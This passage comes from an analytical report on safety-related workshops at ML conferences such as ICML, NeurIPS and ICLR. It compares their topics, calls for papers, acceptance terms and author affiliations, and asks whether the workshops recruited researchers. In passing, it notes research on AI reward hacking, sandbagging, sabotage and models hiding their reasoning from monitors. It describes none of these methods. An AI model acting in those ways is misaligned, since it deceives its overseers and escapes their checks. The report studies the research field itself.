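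| Evaluation | 2 (4%) | 4 (4%) |
| Interpret | 1 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| Secure | 1 (2%) | 3 (3%) |
| Safe | 2 (4%) | 2 (2%) |
| Trust | 2 (4%) | 6 (6%) |

Agents were the only topic that became much more common. Evaluation grew no faster than the conference, and interpretability and security started from a single title each. The workshops on agents cover varied subjects, including conversation, operating systems, medical imaging and business software. In 2024, one of the two titles on agents was also about safety. In 2026, Agents in the Wild is the only one of the 23 titles on agents that includes the word "safety", although a few others, such as Who Verifies the Agents?, are about the reliability of agents.

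General workshops with "safety" in their titles, such as the ML Safety Workshop in 2022 and Next Generation of AI Safety in 2024, no longer appear on the ICML and NeurIPS lists for 2025 and 2026. In 2026 the ICML chairs advised against topics as general as "AI Safety", which may have put some teams off. The remaining workshops with "safe" or "safety" in their titles cover more specific topics, such as robots, children or agents.

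Broad workshops continued under other names, mainly "trustworthy" and "responsible". ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, had a very broad scope. Its organizers invited work on interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety, for models that handle language, images, audio or time series. Lily Weng of UC San Diego and Nghia Hoang of Washington State University organized it with Tengfei Ma, Jake Snell, Francesco Croce, Chandan Singh of Microsoft, Subarna Tripathi of Intel and Lam Nguyen of IBM.

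They accepted 144 papers, more than the ML Safety Workshop had in 2022. Many covered subjects familiar from the security workshops, such as backdoors and adversarial attacks, but others dealt with reward hacking, sandbagging, sabotage, and models that learn to hide their reasoning from monitors. Hardly anyone had presented such work at the security and trustworthiness workshops of 2021 and 2022. Researchers worried about advanced AI could now submit to a workshop on trustworthiness without changing their topic, so they had less need for one with "safety" in its title.

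Some people who had organized safety workshops also moved to narrower subjects that the counting rule leaves out. In 2025, Beyza Ermis of Next Generation of AI Safety and the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn helped organize a NeurIPS workshop on evaluating language models. Ermis's former co-organizer Tatsunori Hashimoto helped organize a workshop on reasoning. Among the SoLaR organizers, Laura Ruis helped organize a workshop on cognition in deep learning models, Kayo Yin helped organize Mechanistic Interpretability, and Roberta Raileanu helped organize an ICML workshop on agents that operate a computer. Raileanu's team listed safeguards last of four topics, after learning methods, coordination and interfaces.

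Bo Li helped organize three workshops in 2025, assuming the name refers to the same person each time. Two were at ICML, one on removing harmful or private knowledge from trained models and one on how training data affects trustworthiness. The third was Lock-LLM. All three had narrower topics than TSRML or the two editions of Socially Responsible Machine Learning that she had helped organize before.

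The broad safety workshops were thus partly replaced by narrower ones and by broad workshops on trustworthiness, but neither kind made up for the decline at NeurIPS. The lists do not show whether fewer people wanted to run safety workshops there or the chairs rejected more of them. The conferences would have to publish the topics of rejected proposals, as ICML did for agents, to settle this.

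## What the calls for papers offered and who answered

A conference's chairs decide which workshops take place, but the organizers have to attract papers, which they do mainly through the call for papers. Between 2019 and 2026, most safety workshops offered terms that put very little burden on authors.

### Seven calls compared

None of the seven workshops in the table published formal proceedings, and all used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) falls outside the counting rule, but its organizers described their terms more fully than most. A dash in the table means the call mentioned no prize.

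| Workshop | Pages | Work under review elsewhere | Work already published | Prizes | Kinds of work welcomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 4 recommended, 8 at most | Yes | Only with a meaningful extension | – | Research on specification, robustness or assurance |
| TSRML, NeurIPS 2022 | 6 recommended | Yes | Some overlap allowed | – | Any aspect of trustworthy or socially responsible ML |
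| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | 4 or 8 | Yes | No | $1,750 | Research, negative results, software, datasets, tutorials, position pieces |
| Models of Human Feedback, ICML 2024 | 4 to 8 | Yes | No | – | Ongoing work, in fields from robotics to behavioral economics |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2024 | 5 | Yes | Only non-scientific papers | – | Research, position papers, policy papers, work in progress |
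| Safe Generative AI, NeurIPS 2024 | 4 to 8 | Yes | No | 1 to 3 awards | Ongoing and unpublished research |
| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 | 4 or 9 | Yes | No | – | Research on six groups of topics |

The organizers differed mainly in their rules on previously published or presented work. TSRML accepted papers that overlapped with an author's recent publications, but not papers already presented at NeurIPS or other machine learning conferences. SoLaR required scientific papers to be new, but let lawyers and philosophers submit papers that had already appeared outside the main machine learning venues. Scholars from other disciplines therefore did not have to write something new for a machine learning audience.

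In 2024 the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, but in 2026 the organizers welcomed papers accepted for ICML's main program. Including such papers probably raises the standard of a workshop, but it makes the number of papers a poorer measure of how much new work there is.

Some organizers were stricter. Another NeurIPS 2022 workshop on trustworthy AI required one author to attend and present the paper. Authors could submit the same paper to a second NeurIPS workshop only if that workshop had no proceedings and took place on a different day. The SafeAI workshop at AAAI published formal proceedings. According to AAAI's *SafeAI 2022* (2022), technical papers had to be six to eight pages long, and reviewers could see the authors' names unless the authors removed them.

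Cash prizes were mostly small. The Mechanistic Interpretability organizers gave $1,000, $500 and $250 to the three best papers in 2024, in total less than 2 percent of what the ML Safety Workshop had offered in 2022. The second prize went to a paper with four authors, or $125 each. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) presents the result as a source of pride for the university, so the authors probably valued the recognition more than the money.

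### Why academics would accept

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS and allowed up to nine pages, the same limit as NeurIPS's main program, so researchers could submit those papers almost unchanged. Those with only a preliminary result could write four pages instead.

If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the student can still send it to ICLR or ICML, which formal proceedings like SafeAI's would have made harder.

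Workshop submissions have a good chance of acceptance. The ICML Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (2024) told reviewers that it was "generally leaning towards acceptance" unless a paper had glaring technical flaws or raised ethical concerns. ICML's main conference accepted 27.5 percent of submissions that year (ICML, 2024).

Few safety workshops publish the number of papers they receive, but acceptance rates are available for two workshops on other subjects. The NeurIPS 2025 workshop on evaluating language models accepted 188 of 244 papers, or 77 percent, and chose five for talks. *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024) reports that a NeurIPS workshop on AI in education accepted 33 of 48, or 69 percent, even though every paper had at least three reviews. Both rates are within the usual range of 50 to 90 percent.

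Authors do not wait long either. The Mechanistic Interpretability organizers promised decisions 25 days after their 2024 deadline, and the workshop was about a month later. The Safe Generative AI organizers originally planned to decide within a week. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take around three months to publish a paper, which he considers very slow for research on the most advanced models.

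A machine learning student may be going to the conference anyway. ICML 2024 had 9,095 registered participants, including those online, and a poster gives strangers a reason to talk to the presenter. The organizers of the Safe Machine Learning workshop offered to speed up reviews for authors who expected a long wait for a US visa.

Employers also give workshop papers some credit. MCML (2026), a machine learning research center in Munich, announced that its researchers had 88 papers at ICML 2026 and listed the 16 workshop papers separately from the 72 in the main program.

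Authors have to see that their work fits a workshop's listed topics. The organizers of ICLR's 2026 workshop listed adversarial attacks, formal verification, and uncertainty and confidence estimation, among many other topics. A researcher in any of these areas could submit a paper without first deciding whether it was safety research.

Most of these advantages are not specific to safety workshops. The workshop on AI in education was also non-archival and double-blind, and its acceptance rate was similar. The terms can explain why academics send papers to workshops at all, but not why they would choose a safety workshop over one on optimization. The topic lists and the 2022 prizes explain that choice better.

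Some evidence suggests that submission rules can keep people away. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups who study the inner workings of language models. One grew up around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, while the other came largely from outside language research and included many people worried about existential risk. The second group preferred machine learning conferences and new workshops, and ACL's preprint policy was one of the things that discouraged it from using ACL venues. ACL has since changed the policy, but Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote too soon afterwards to tell whether this would bring in many of that group.

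### A robustness paper that needed no changes

*ModelNet40-C*, a benchmark of damaged three-dimensional shapes, appeared at the Socially Responsible Machine Learning workshop in 2022. Jiachen Sun and Morley Mao of the University of Michigan wrote it with three others.

Sun and Mao had been working on related problems since at least 2021, when they co-wrote two papers at that year's edition. One was about defending against deliberate attacks on models that recognize *point clouds*, which are sets of points in space like those a laser scanner records. The other was about adversarial patches, printed patterns that mislead a vision system. In 2022 they moved from attacks to accidental damage, a closely related topic in robustness research.

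The workshop listed robustness among its topics, and *ModelNet40-C* already had "robustness benchmark" in its title, so the paper needed no added argument about social responsibility.

The paper would have suited other safety workshops just as well. Research on damaged scans would have fitted the topic of adaptation in the 2019 Safe Machine Learning call. In 2026, the organizers of Principled Design for Trustworthy AI asked for work on robustness to shifts in the data. The same research could have counted as "safe", "socially responsible" or "trustworthy" machine learning, depending on the year.

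But Sun may have heard about the workshop from Chaowei Xiao and Anima Anandkumar rather than found it through its topic list. They helped organize the 2021 edition and co-wrote his paper on defending point cloud models.

### Who came

The ICML Socially Responsible Machine Learning workshop's *Accepted Paper* (2021) and ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2022) both list authors' affiliations, so readers can count how many were academics.

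| | ICML 2021 | ICLR 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 25 | 28 |
| Author entries | 95 | 102 |
| At a university | 74 (78%) | 86 (84%) |
| At a company only | 16 (17%) | 13 (13%) |
| Elsewhere, or no affiliation given | 5 (5%) | 3 (3%) |
| Papers whose first-listed author was at a university | 22 (88%) | 26 (93%) |

Every name on every paper counts as one entry, so someone with three papers counts three times. Authors with both a university and a company affiliation count under universities, which affects five entries in 2021. Research institutes that train doctoral students also count as universities.

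The count has several weaknesses. Authors reported their own affiliations, and not always consistently. James Zou, for example, appears under Stanford on three papers in 2021 and under Microsoft on a fourth. The lists also leave out rejected authors and people who attended without a paper. More importantly, the count has no baseline from workshops on other subjects. Universities probably supply most of the authors at any ICML workshop, so a share of about 80 percent does not show that safety attracted academics more than other subjects did.

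Some company authors worked at financial firms rather than AI developers. Four of the 16 in 2021 were at American Express, and four of the 13 in 2022 were at J.P. Morgan. The American Express paper was about fairness and the J.P. Morgan paper was about explaining a model's decisions, both of which matter to lenders.

Nobody on either list gave a safety nonprofit as their affiliation. There were fewer such nonprofits then, but many alignment researchers also avoided machine learning venues. According to Transformer, David Krueger wrote in 2023 that when he asked people outside academia why, they tended to say they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

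Short papers and easy terms help people who lack time or experience, but they don't help persuade people who believe there is nobody new worth talking to. The ML Safety organizers seem to have had such readers in mind, because their forum announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), includes a paragraph on how academic workshops work, which no academic would have needed. They were therefore trying to bring alignment researchers into academic venues as well as to interest academics in existential risk.

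Only five of the 82 authors on the 2021 list are also on the 2022 list: Sun, Mao, Zhiding Yu, Steven Wu and Himabindu Lakkaraju. Six of the ten organizers returned. Few authors returned partly because the series moved to a different conference, and many researchers would not have had a second suitable paper ready within nine months.

Comparison with a later workshop, Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, is limited because it lists only the titles of its 144 papers. It does list affiliations for its 14 organizers and invited speakers, 11 of whom were at universities. But they are a poor guide to who submitted papers, since the organizers chose the speakers.

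Twenty-seven of the paper titles (19 percent) contain a form of "robust", "adversarial", "attack", "backdoor" or "poison". By a rough count, another 14 are about deception, sabotage, reward hacking or the supervision of models that might misbehave.

### Later papers and careers

At least four authors from the 2021 workshop later helped organize workshops on safety or closely related subjects: Hobbhahn (evaluating language models), Neel Nanda (Mechanistic Interpretability), Ahmad Beirami (Next Generation of AI Safety) and Zou (Red Teaming GenAI).

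Four out of 82 is fairly high for such a small workshop, but it is weak evidence that the workshop changed anyone's career. Zou already ran a research group at Stanford and had co-written four of the papers. One of Nanda's two co-authors, Jonathan Uesato, had helped organize Safe Machine Learning in 2019. Hobbhahn, who wrote his paper alone, is the most likely newcomer, but his paper was about benchmarks that benefit society, so he was presumably interested in the subject before he read the call.

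Some workshop papers later appeared at main conferences. Kevin Wang and colleagues presented their analysis of GPT-2 small at the ML Safety Workshop in December 2022 and at ICLR in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the paper as an example of how mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences.

The workshop can hardly have led Wang's team to ICLR, though. Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, so Wang and colleagues would have submitted their paper before they presented it at the workshop. Many other papers probably followed the same path, since all seven workshops in the table accepted work under review elsewhere. The Safe Generative AI organizers, for instance, set a deadline in early October 2024 and welcomed papers already under review for ICLR 2025. A later conference paper shows that the work was good, but not that the workshop improved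 it.

Attendance is better evidence that a workshop met a need. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that more than 600 people attended the series' NeurIPS 2025 edition. The first edition, a year and a half earlier, accepted 93 papers.

Researchers explaining how they got into the field tend to mention influences other than workshops. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs newcomers with mentors, as an important way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. These accounts are mostly about people who set out to work on alignment. A robustness researcher who gradually took up safety problems might give a different account, or might not think of it as entering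 a field.

### Recruitment or existing interest

Workshops may have recruited academics to safety research, or they may have followed an interest that academics already had.

The best case that workshops recruit researchers comes from a neighboring field. In 2018, researchers who studied the inner workings of language models started a workshop called BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience, and that the workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL added interpretability to its main program. But the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, also spread during those years and made many people want to know how such models work, so ACL might well have added the subject without the workshop.

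*Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) recommends that conferences deliberately use workshops this way. Workshop chairs would tell program chairs which subjects were growing, and the program chairs would name those subjects in the main call for papers. Safety entered ICML's main call at some point before 2026, which is consistent with this pattern but could also be an effect of ChatGPT.

Critics of the field also tend to see recruitment, though mainly by other means. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how people concerned about existential risk built a research community. They examined four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforced each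 other, and that large donations helped spread the ideas.

The ML Safety Workshop fits Ahmed and colleagues' account well, since its organizers advertised it on forums, collected research papers and offered prizes. But the four parts of their account don't include conference workshops. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads online forums and takes a job at a technology company without attending a workshop. They also chose not to examine neighboring communities in depth, so they say little about why a fairness or robustness researcher would submit a paper.

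The paper appeared in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argue that a small group of industrialists appears to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If so, an open call alone would not bring every view of safety into a workshop. Some safety workshops did invite criticism. SoLaR's organizers, for example, cited a paper that compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry.

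The timing of the calls supports the view that workshops followed existing interest. The Mechanistic Interpretability organizers opened submissions on 12 May 2024 and closed them on 29 May. Seventeen days is too short to do a research project from scratch, so most of the 93 accepted papers must have been well under way when the call opened. The late call for Models of Human Feedback is further evidence, as is Nanda's description of the interpretability workshop as a "lagging indicator".

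Interest in safety was also growing outside the workshops. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra had compared their suspicion to the way people react to religious recruiters, but she now describes safety as a very hot topic with plenty of students. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. The number of safety workshops did not grow nearly as fast, so the workshops are unlikely to have caused most of the growth in interest.

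Some of the apparent growth may also come from relabeling. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many academics began to call their work "mechanistic interpretability" because funders and students wanted it, although they had used similar methods for years. A robustness researcher who submits to a workshop on "trustworthy" AI may also be relabeling existing work. If so, workshops could attract many papers with little effect on what people study.

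This evidence suggests that workshops mostly followed academics' interest. They may still have influenced some undecided people, especially students choosing a subject, and introduced researchers who later worked together, but a list of accepted papers would not show either effect.

Better data could settle much of this, and the simplest would be the date of each paper's first draft or preprint. If most papers existed before the call went out, the workshop did not cause most of them. Researchers could also compare what each author published in the five years before and after a workshop. Those who had never written about safety before the workshop, and kept writing about it afterwards, would be the people it most likely drew into the field. Someone would have to read the papers instead of searching their titles, to avoid counting relabeled work as new research.

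Many authors would have changed direction anyway, so a comparison group is necessary. Authors whose papers a workshop narrowly rejected would be a reasonable choice, because they had shown the same interest. Organizers would have to share review scores. With acceptance rates around 75 percent, a single workshop would also have too few rejections for a useful comparison.

The conferences also have data on whole workshops. Over the next few years, someone could check whether research grows faster on the subjects of the 44 workshops ICML accepted in 2026 than on those of the roughly 26 proposals it rejected in the final round, though few of those proposals would be about safety and some of the rejected teams will have gone to NeurIPS instead. Organizers could learn something sooner by asking on the submission form whether the author would have written the paper without the workshop.
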